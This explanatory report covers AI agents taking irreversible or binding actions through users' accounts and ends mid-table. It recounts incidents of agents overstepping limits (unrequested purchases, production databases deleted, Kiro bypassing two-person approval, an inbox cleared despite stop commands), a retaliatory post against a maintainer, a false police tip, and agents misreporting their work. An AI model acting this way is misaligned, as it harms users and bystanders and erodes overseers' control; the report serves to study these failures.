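# Irreversible and binding actions taken by AI agents on a user's behalf

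## What it means for an AI agent to act in a person's name

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as sending an email or placing an order, to carry out a user's request. The user is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text that a person can use or ignore, an agent changes something outside the conversation, such as a calendar, a bank balance, or a stranger's inbox.

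AI agents have only recently become able to do many online tasks for their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) dates this change to late 2025. Before then, agents fell short on so many online tasks that hardly anyone needed to ask which ones they should perform. Personal assistants soon followed, and according to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), they went from hobby to commercial product in less than a year. They make bookings, send messages and publish posts through their owners' accounts. Most of what agents do is low-risk and easy to reverse. The difficulty lies with two overlapping groups of actions, those with effects that nobody can undo and those that commit the user because a court, an employer or an audience will treat them as the user's own decision.

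### How a request becomes an action

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs a person's input. In one example, Claude handles a batch of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense through the user's company system. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, Claude might stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

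A language model only produces text, and an action happens when other software reads that text and acts on it. To send an email, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to a piece of software, such as send_email with a recipient, a subject and a body. The program around the model checks the call against any rules the user or developer has set, then passes it to the mail service along with proof that the user has logged in. The mail service sends the message and returns a result, which the model uses to plan its next step.

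Many agents discover and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that Anthropic created and later gave to a foundation. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 version of the specification, treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model chooses and calls them based on its own reading of the context and the user's prompts. It requires every request to carry certain metadata, but it only recommends that a human with the power to deny a call "should" be in the loop. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation, so software that never asks anyone for approval can still conform.

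An agent's action looks like the user's own because the agent presents the user's proof of login. Heaton writes that an employee typically grants access at work by clicking "Allow" when a new app asks to read mail, see the calendar and open files, and that most Microsoft 365 setups do nothing to prevent this. Pattison and colleagues describe rougher methods, in which an agent can steer a browser where the user has already signed in, or reuse the user's cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor. People have good reason to grant wide access. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt, is most useful when it has full access to the user's inbox, calendar, programs and chat apps.

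Some newer designs, including MiniScope and SUDP, keep the user's login away from the agent (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). MiniScope relays the agent's requests during a session without exposing reusable credentials to it. In SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a standardised description of the operation, and then carries out the matching operation. Such designs limit what a confused or hijacked agent can do, but its actions still appear to outsiders as the user's, as when an email comes from the user's address. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes a right for account holders to use agents, similarly defines the agent as representing the account holder without replacing them as the contracting party.

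### Permission, undoing and commitment

Because an AI agent acts through the user's account, people can easily confuse whether the user authorised an action, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether others will treat it as coming from the user.

What a user has authorised is often unclear. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a person who delegates a task also hands over much of the discretion in doing it, since a request to fix some code does not specify how. The agent has to decide the rest, and sometimes it does things nobody wanted. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, whether or not harm follows. For example, the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant named Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, citing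 a Forbes report). Mittal and colleagues also cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted an agent's overreach even though the task had succeeded.

The user's permission may also not be enough, because many platforms' terms of service forbid automated access. Pattison and colleagues see a US standard forming in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs the platform's authorisation as well as the user's.

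A user's permission for an action does not affect whether it can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an action to be restorable: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the user already has the power to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. An agent's edit to a private draft meets these conditions if the program keeps old versions. An audit log may hold the complete record without giving the user a way to restore it. Restoring can also do damage. If a colleague has worked on the same file since the agent's edit, replacing it with the saved copy erases the colleague's work.

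An action is compensable if it can't be undone but a further action can make up for it at a known, limited cost. Yeh's booking had a $200 cancellation fee, so by this definition it was compensable at $200. Waghmare and Sufi warn against inferring too much from a refund, because it may not cover other consequences. A compensable action can also do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or compensate for them. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, uses the same criterion. Disclosure is the standard example, because people who have read a message still know what it contained after the sender deletes it.

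An identity-binding act, such as signing a purchase order, is one that others may treat as the person's own word or decision, so that it commits the person legally or affects their reputation. The law has rules for when a program's act counts as a person's. Effects on reputation depend less on formal rules, since readers usually assume that the person named on a message wrote it.

Undoing and commitment vary independently, as four ordinary actions show.

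| Action | Can the user undo it? | Will others take it as the user's word? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private draft that has a version history | Yes, in full | No |
| Deleting a private file that has no backup | No | No |
| Signing an order that the buyer may cancel | Yes, sometimes for a fee | Yes |
| Emailing a resignation to an employer | Often only if the employer agrees | Yes |

Actions in any row may be authorised or unauthorised. A user who asks for a file to be deleted and regrets it a minute later has still lost the file. Vogel reports that another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, complained that Instinct sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. The email went out as hers, but she described the content as innocuous, so the damage was mostly to her trust in the assistant. A permission check would have caught Stanton's email but allowed the regretted deletion. Waghmare and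 Sufi base their whole scheme on this distinction between being allowed to call a tool and being able to reverse what it does.

### A resignation, a contract, a payment and a post

Four acts account for many of the ways an agent can commit a person. The acts differ in who relies on them and how soon that reliance makes them hard to undo.

On January 28, 2025, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered most full-time federal employees a deferred resignation. To accept, according to OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025), an employee had to reply from a government account, type "Resign" and press send. The reply counted as a formal resignation effective September 30. According to an OPM spokesperson in the Daily Herald, 75,000 employees took the offer. The scheme did not involve AI, but it shows that access to a mailbox can be enough to end a person's job. The account itself served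 as the check on identity, so an agent with permission to send mail from it could have completed every step with a single tool call.

The employer and whoever takes over the work can begin relying on a resignation within days. OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions* told employees that they could ask to rescind at any time, but that the agencies' plan to reassign roles quickly would likely be a valid reason to refuse. The British position is broadly similar. *How to resign*, from the UK's public workplace advice service, Acas, says an employer cannot reject a resignation and does not have to accept a request to withdraw it, though it should consider one seriously.

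Yeh's dinner reservation can serve as an example of a contract. The restaurant relies on the booking as soon as it comes in, since it holds the table and may turn other guests away. Cancelling costs the restaurant more as the evening approaches, and it may charge a cancellation fee to account for this.

The fee is also the payment in Yeh's case. A seller relies on a payment almost at once, because it sees an approval within seconds and may ship the goods the same day. A contract and its payment usually happen together, but here they are separate. Cancelling the table would end the contract and trigger the fee.

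In the post, Heaton retells a Business Insider account of Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac set up an agent to write him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat he had named "My Personal Exec Team". Instead, the agent posted the first report to a channel named "Exec-team" in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The report contained his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. Mac had connected Slack to one of his agents, but all of them shared the same connections. The read-only limit on the bank accounts held, but it did not prevent the disclosure because the agent sent the report through Slack.

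A company channel has a small audience, but what matters in this case also applies to larger ones. Readers rely on a post as soon as they read it, so deleting it later only keeps it from people who have not seen it yet. Readers also assume the account holder posted it. Mac's head of product wrote to say he thought Mac had meant to post the company's balance, apparently without considering that someone other than Mac might have posted it.

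### How much agents do on their own

An agent's design partly determines how often it performs such acts without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives direction and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off on something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay's central claim is that developers choose the level separately from the agent's abilities, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy.

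The usual way to keep a user in the approver's position is an approval gate, where software holds an agent's action until a person or a checking program allows it. In Claude's apps, users can set a standing rule for each kind of action: always allow, needs approval, or block. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user lets Claude read the calendar freely but requires approval before it sends an invitation.

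People loosen these settings as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. This works better for code than for email, because interrupting an agent can't undo a message it has already sent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

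Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, with a higher share for the simplest tasks (87%) than for complex ones (67%). Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

The 0.8% figure is also probably too low for a personal assistant. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers routinely keep earlier versions of their files, and the data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when personal agents were only starting to spread. An assistant that runs someone's inbox and pays with their card will make a different mix of calls. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so some of the actions may have been simulations. The figure also covers only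 irreversible actions, so it excludes an order that the buyer can cancel, even though the order binds the buyer until they cancel it.

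## Documented cases of agents buying, posting and deleting for their users

Several people have described in detail how an agent bought, deleted or published something without being asked. The most useful accounts quote the original request, so readers can judge whether the agent overreached, and explain how the person found out. Public incident databases contain hundreds more cases, in less detail.

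### Purchases and sign-ups

In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls its own web browser. In an article that NZ Herald republished, he writes that he gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He also gave it access to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

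Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another delivery service, Instacart, and stopped sending updates. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had paid $13.19 for a dozen eggs, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. It reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

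The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists this purchase as *Incident 1028* and describes the request as a price comparison that did not authorise a transaction. That seems right, although Fowler had loosened the request slightly by letting Operator add eggs on the first site.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so his case was probably not the only one. OpenAI also promised better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. This suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model recognising when it needed permission. If so, a model that misread the request could also skip the check.

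The eggs arrived, and Fowler published a photograph of the carton. He doesn't mention a refund in his article, but a refund would have covered the whole loss, so the order was compensable.

A sign-up can cost more than a single order because the charges continue until the user notices. Smith (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Posta was not sure what else the agent had touched.

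This case is weaker evidence than Fowler's itemised, first-hand account. Smith presents it as one of three experiences that led Solo.io to build a tool for monitoring agents on employees' laptops, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise it. In another, the chief executive's husband asked Claude to fix a problem on his computer. Claude also changed other settings without telling him, and he didn't find out for days. A similar delay with a paid cloud service would add to the bill. The user can stop future charges by cancelling, but can recover earlier ones only if the provider agrees.

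### Deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces her posts about what happened next, with a description of her screenshot. The agent began running commands to clear out the inbox. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

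Yue had tried the same instruction on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. She says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to fit the limited amount of text the model can take in. By her account, the shortened version left out her instruction to wait. If she is right, the model no longer had the instruction, so the agent did not disregard it. Her earlier test could not have exposed the problem if the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. But compaction does not explain why the agent kept going after three new commands to stop.

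Yue's instruction to wait existed only in the conversation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of 695 incidents, argues that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition is not a firm boundary. A mail tool that blocked deletions without approval would have kept blocking them after compaction.

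Wang and colleagues report that Yue lost more than 200 emails and call the deletion irreversible, but Yue may have been able to restore them. According to a note in one of the agent's commands, the aim was to "trash" everything in the inbox older than February 15 except a list of messages to keep, and Gmail normally holds messages in the trash for 30 days.

Other users had less chance of recovering what they lost. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a person's own files, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs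 had disappeared.

A backup helps only if the agent cannot delete it too. During a routine task, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live production database of the software company PocketOS, along with every backup stored at the same level. The agent used an access token, or digital key, that someone had issued for managing internet domains but that also allowed it to delete live data. The deletion took roughly nine seconds, so nobody at PocketOS could realistically have stepped in, whereas Yue had about three minutes to react.

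### Public statements

A false or hostile statement is harder to repair than a purchase because the damage depends on what readers believe. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had written up this task for novice programmers to learn from. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

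The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". In effect, the agent had standing permission to make any public statement without approval. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and said they had not reviewed the post. When the agent reported negative reactions, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

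Nobody has verified this account, and the operator had reason to play down their part. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an agent. His main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. He reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have done that work by hand, but the operator could still have sent a short message telling the agent to retaliate.

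The agent's instructions may have encouraged the attack. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a plain-text file that both the operator and the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when either was added. Shambaugh stresses that the file was tame and used none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

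The agent later posted an apology but left the original post up. Shambaugh spent hours on the same day writing his own account, which he says worked "for now". He credits this to already knowing how such agents operate and having the time to respond. He reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. His count is informal, but it suggests that a correction does not reach everyone who reads the original. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

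Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record. Deleting the account would have destroyed evidence he could use to defend himself.

MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, so readers did not know whom to hold responsible. If it had posted from its operator's personal account, they would probably have attributed the attack to the operator. Wang and colleagues include a similar case involving Anysphere's coding product Cursor. Its AI support agent, which signed its replies "Sam", told customers that a login bug was expected behaviour under a policy limiting them to a single device. No such policy existed. Because the reply came through the official support channel, customers took it as a statement from the company, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

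An agent can also give false information to the authorities. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses several cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, including by submitting sensitive forms. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders on July 18, 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. No consumer had requested this; the model was in an Anthropic test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

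The submission began, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect. According to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had told Claude not to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

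Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The police tip seems different, because Claude's list of forbidden actions did not clearly cover a false witness statement. A ban on all form submissions could have prevented the tip, but it would also have ruled out many harmless tasks.

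According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The tip did little harm only because a filter happened to catch it. If a detective had followed it up, a correction in October could not have recovered the time spent.

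### Resignations, job offers and signatures

In none of the incidents that Wang and colleagues describe individually did an agent resign from a job, accept a job offer or sign a document for its user. The nearest cases are Fowler's order, which was a contract as well as a payment, and Posta's sign-up, since opening an AWS account normally means accepting Amazon's terms.

This gap is only weak evidence that such acts do not happen. An employee whose agent sent a resignation would probably try to settle privately with the employer, and neither side would gain much from publicity. Such acts are also technically no harder than the documented ones, since access to a mailbox can be enough, as it was under the US government's deferred resignation offer.

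### The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents

To find out what forms such failures take, Wang and colleagues searched two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy (AIAAIC) repository, which together held 3,754 records on June 17, 2026. They selected records that involved any of 98 agent products, carried the databases' "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. This gave them 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They then checked each record against its news sources and excluded 255 because the system was not a deployed agent, it had caused no actual failure, or the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

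The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 incidents in the study are about three-quarters of the eligible total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failures.

Two of the researchers built the categories from the incidents. They began with 200 chosen at random, wrote a short description of what had gone wrong in each, and grouped similar descriptions into failure modes. They revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 failure modes. They also coded each incident by the agent's level of autonomy. They coded 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. They coded 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent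 took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

Both researchers coded the same 139 incidents separately to check that the categories did not depend on who applied them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes, which is high for judgements based on news reports. The table gives the results for all 12 modes. One incident can show several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

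| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether a human checked it | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
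| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
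| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or bring in a human, and this does not restore control | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose gradually extends to other activities | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
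| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

Boundary violation is the most common mode and the closest to overreach. The purchase of Fowler's eggs and the attack on Shambaugh are both examples. But the category also includes incidents that didn't involve acting through a user's account, and 170 of its 261 incidents are low-autonomy. In one of these, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The 91 high-autonomy cases are therefore a better guide to how many documented incidents involved an agent doing more than its user asked. Boundary violations account for about 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy, so there is no sign in the records that overreach is specific to highly autonomous agents.

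In contrast, 54 of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention involved high autonomy. The PocketOS incident, which took nine seconds, is one example. In another, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by making the request look like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. Part of the imbalance arises because users can usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. In most of the low-autonomy exceptions, the output went straight to its audience, as when Apple's notification summaries announced the winner of a darts championship before the final.

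The coders classed 42 of the 695 incidents as having no effective repair. They assigned a mode only when the news reports supported it, and neither database records whether anyone could undo the outcome, so the other 653 may include outcomes that nobody repaired. Some of the clearest cases harmed people who had never used the agent. While testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waitlist. When the user asked it to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

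Restrictions that people had set in advance also failed. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit instruction in its prompt to freeze changes. At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access for a bug fix, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve production changes. It deleted and recreated a system, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

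Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends heavily on the agent's setup, including how much it does between points of human involvement. If Operator had only been able to report prices, the same request for eggs would have produced a list. The cases they describe support this conclusion, but the study could not test it by giving one model the same task under different settings. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, with the high-autonomy ones mostly in the later years, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products. The high-autonomy group also includes both agents whose users approved a plan beforehand and agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards, so the counts do not measure how much requiring approval beforehand helps.

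Records like these can show that a failure happens and what form it takes, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period. The databases also depend on publicity. Wang and colleagues expect them to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and to miss most failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed. The Philadelphia tip was in police records for more than two months without anyone knowing that an AI had written it, and it became public only because Anthropic searched its own logs and published what it found.

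## What users and recipients say about actions delegated to an agent

People who use agents every day run into many failures that are never recorded in an incident database. Their posts, survey answers and interviews show which of these failures bother them. The recipients of an agent's messages matter too, because their reactions determine how an action affects the user's reputation.

### What users complain about

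The largest collection of complaints comes from Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech. They gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and related tools. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect or want. These include an agent claiming to have updated a file it never touched, but not an agent merely failing to solve a coding problem.

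The researchers drafted their categories from 120 posts, then used GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for failures that did not fit them. The search added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then classified the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. Some posts described several, so the table gives each group's share of the 6,623 instances of failure.

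| Group | What the agent does | Categories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Runs on without progress, costs far more than the task warrants, or stops early | 3 | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores instructions, departs from the agreed plan, plans needless work, or fails to adapt | 4 | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Gives a false account of its actions, its tools, the state of the user's files, or its sources | 4 | 17.3% |
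| Autonomy boundaries | Does more than the user allowed, or asks when it should proceed | 6 | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounds too certain, flatters, gives way against the evidence, or overrates its own work | 4 | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals data to people or tools that should not have it | 1 | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a check without achieving its purpose | 1 | 1.9% |

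Most overreach falls under the category of autonomy boundaries. In 498 instances (7.5%), the agent took on work outside the task. In another 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. It asked needlessly in only 81 instances (1.2%). In the rest of the category, agents bypassed a security control, acted outside their assigned role, or gave too much power to agents working under them.

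Complaints that an agent acted without asking outnumber complaints that it asked needlessly by more than three to one. This doesn't show that agents ask too rarely, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about one unnecessary prompt. The totals are also too low. In 95 posts that the researchers labelled themselves, the classifier found only about two-thirds of the failures they identified, though about 95% of the failures it reported matched their labels. The communities mostly discuss coding, so the posts are a poor guide to how agents handle personal email or shopping.

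Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about adherence fell from 31% to 21%, perhaps because models became better at following instructions. The study reports no comparable fall for autonomy boundaries.

To learn how common each failure was, they also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Participants first described a failure of their own from memory, and only 36 could give a specific example. Each then read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories, said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, and rated it from 1 to 5 for severity and for how easy it would be to notice. When prompted by the scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each category. The categories' rankings by participants' experience and by frequency on Reddit were essentially uncorrelated, so the Reddit counts are better evidence of which failures exist than of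 how often they happen.

Participants gave the highest severity ratings to bypassing security controls (4.24) and exposing information (4.14). They rated needless questions at 1.93, one of the lowest scores. They generally expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61 across the categories). They rated taking a consequential step without asking as both severe and hard to notice. This combination is particularly bad when users can undo an action only for a limited time, since a user who doesn't notice a deletion won't look in the trash before it empties.

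People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to keep delegating. Familiarity may have reassured them, but the same pattern would probably appear even if it hadn't. People who never noticed a failure would report not having experienced it, and those whose agents did serious damage may have stopped using them often enough to qualify for the survey. Each category also had only 14 to 17 raters.

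For failures of autonomy, participants tended to suggest changing the agent's permissions. But across all categories, people who had experienced a failure tended to reword their instructions or check the work by hand, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest new permissions. Rewording is quicker, but an instruction can drop out of the agent's context, as apparently happened when Summer Yue told the agent working on her inbox to wait.

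### Regret after a successful task

A user can also accept that an agent did a job competently but regret that it acted without explicit authorisation. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret in *Assistant or Actor*. They observed 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who had all used chatbots but never OpenClaw or a similar agent. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student used OpenClaw for the same five tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the student rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and described the most confusing or risky part. The table gives the average ratings on three of the scales.

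| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task, with large effects in each comparison. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One wrote that sending without a check might be risky, but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

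Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students objected to unauthorised action more than to poor output. The students' comments support this, but the ratings are less clear because the email also had the lowest score for success. Some students may have trusted the agent less because they thought the email was worse, while others may have rated the email lower because the agent had already sent it. The written question asked for something confusing or risky, so the unanimous answer shows what came to mind first, not how much it bothered them.

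Whether the email was unauthorised is also debatable, since the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still expected it to stop for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". By this report's definition, sending the email was not overreach, but the student had not approved its wording. A standing rule that lets an agent send mail also authorises messages before they exist, so the user cannot have approved their wording.

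The researchers argue that students wanted control because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. The submission check was designed to have the highest stakes of any task, yet it produced the least demand for approval. However, the agent only identified a file in that task, and the student could check the file before handing it in. The email was the only task in which the agent did something that reached another person and could not be undone, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two properties. Separating them would take further tasks, such as permanently deleting a private file, which is irreversible but seen by nobody else.

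Smaller surprises also bothered some students. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a new file to their folder. They could delete the file, so some students wanted to be told even about actions they could undo.

All the students did the tasks in the same order, using a version of OpenClaw that sends email without a preview. They were partly reacting to that design, and the study had no comparison group whose agent showed a draft first. Emailing a test account probably worried the students less than emailing a real professor would have. Even so, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts.

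### What ties an action to a person's reputation

The students were imagining how an email might reflect on them. Whether an action actually affects someone's reputation depends on who sees it, whether those people think it is sincere, how long their impression lasts, and whether they believe the person's explanation that an agent did it.

Whether a message embarrasses its sender can depend on who reads it. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about AI clones, which imitate a person on social media using that person's own data. Fourteen of the users, as potential owners of a clone, discussed eight imagined uses, such as replying to friends' posts or turning down invitations. Six of the fourteen each supplied 100 messages for a working chatbot. Eighteen of their friends then talked to the chatbots for five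 minutes, and the six owners returned to read the conversations.

Owners worried that a clone would misjudge its audience, for example by writing to a new colleague as it would to a childhood friend. Their friends said they would rely on a clone more when forming an opinion of someone they did not know well. Close friends can often spot a mistake. When one friend asked a clone about the worst film it had seen, it named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but he knew the owner had never watched it. Most readers of a public post don't know the owner that well, so an agent's mistakes are likely to do more damage with strangers and acquaintances than with friends.

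People value an apology partly for the effort and feeling they think went into it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI label changes this. In the larger of its two experiments, 280 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, then read a message in which he thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. ChatGPT had written all the messages, but only half the participants saw a note saying that parts were "written with the help of AI". The wording was otherwise the same. Participants then rated John's warmth on a scale from 1 to 7.

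| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
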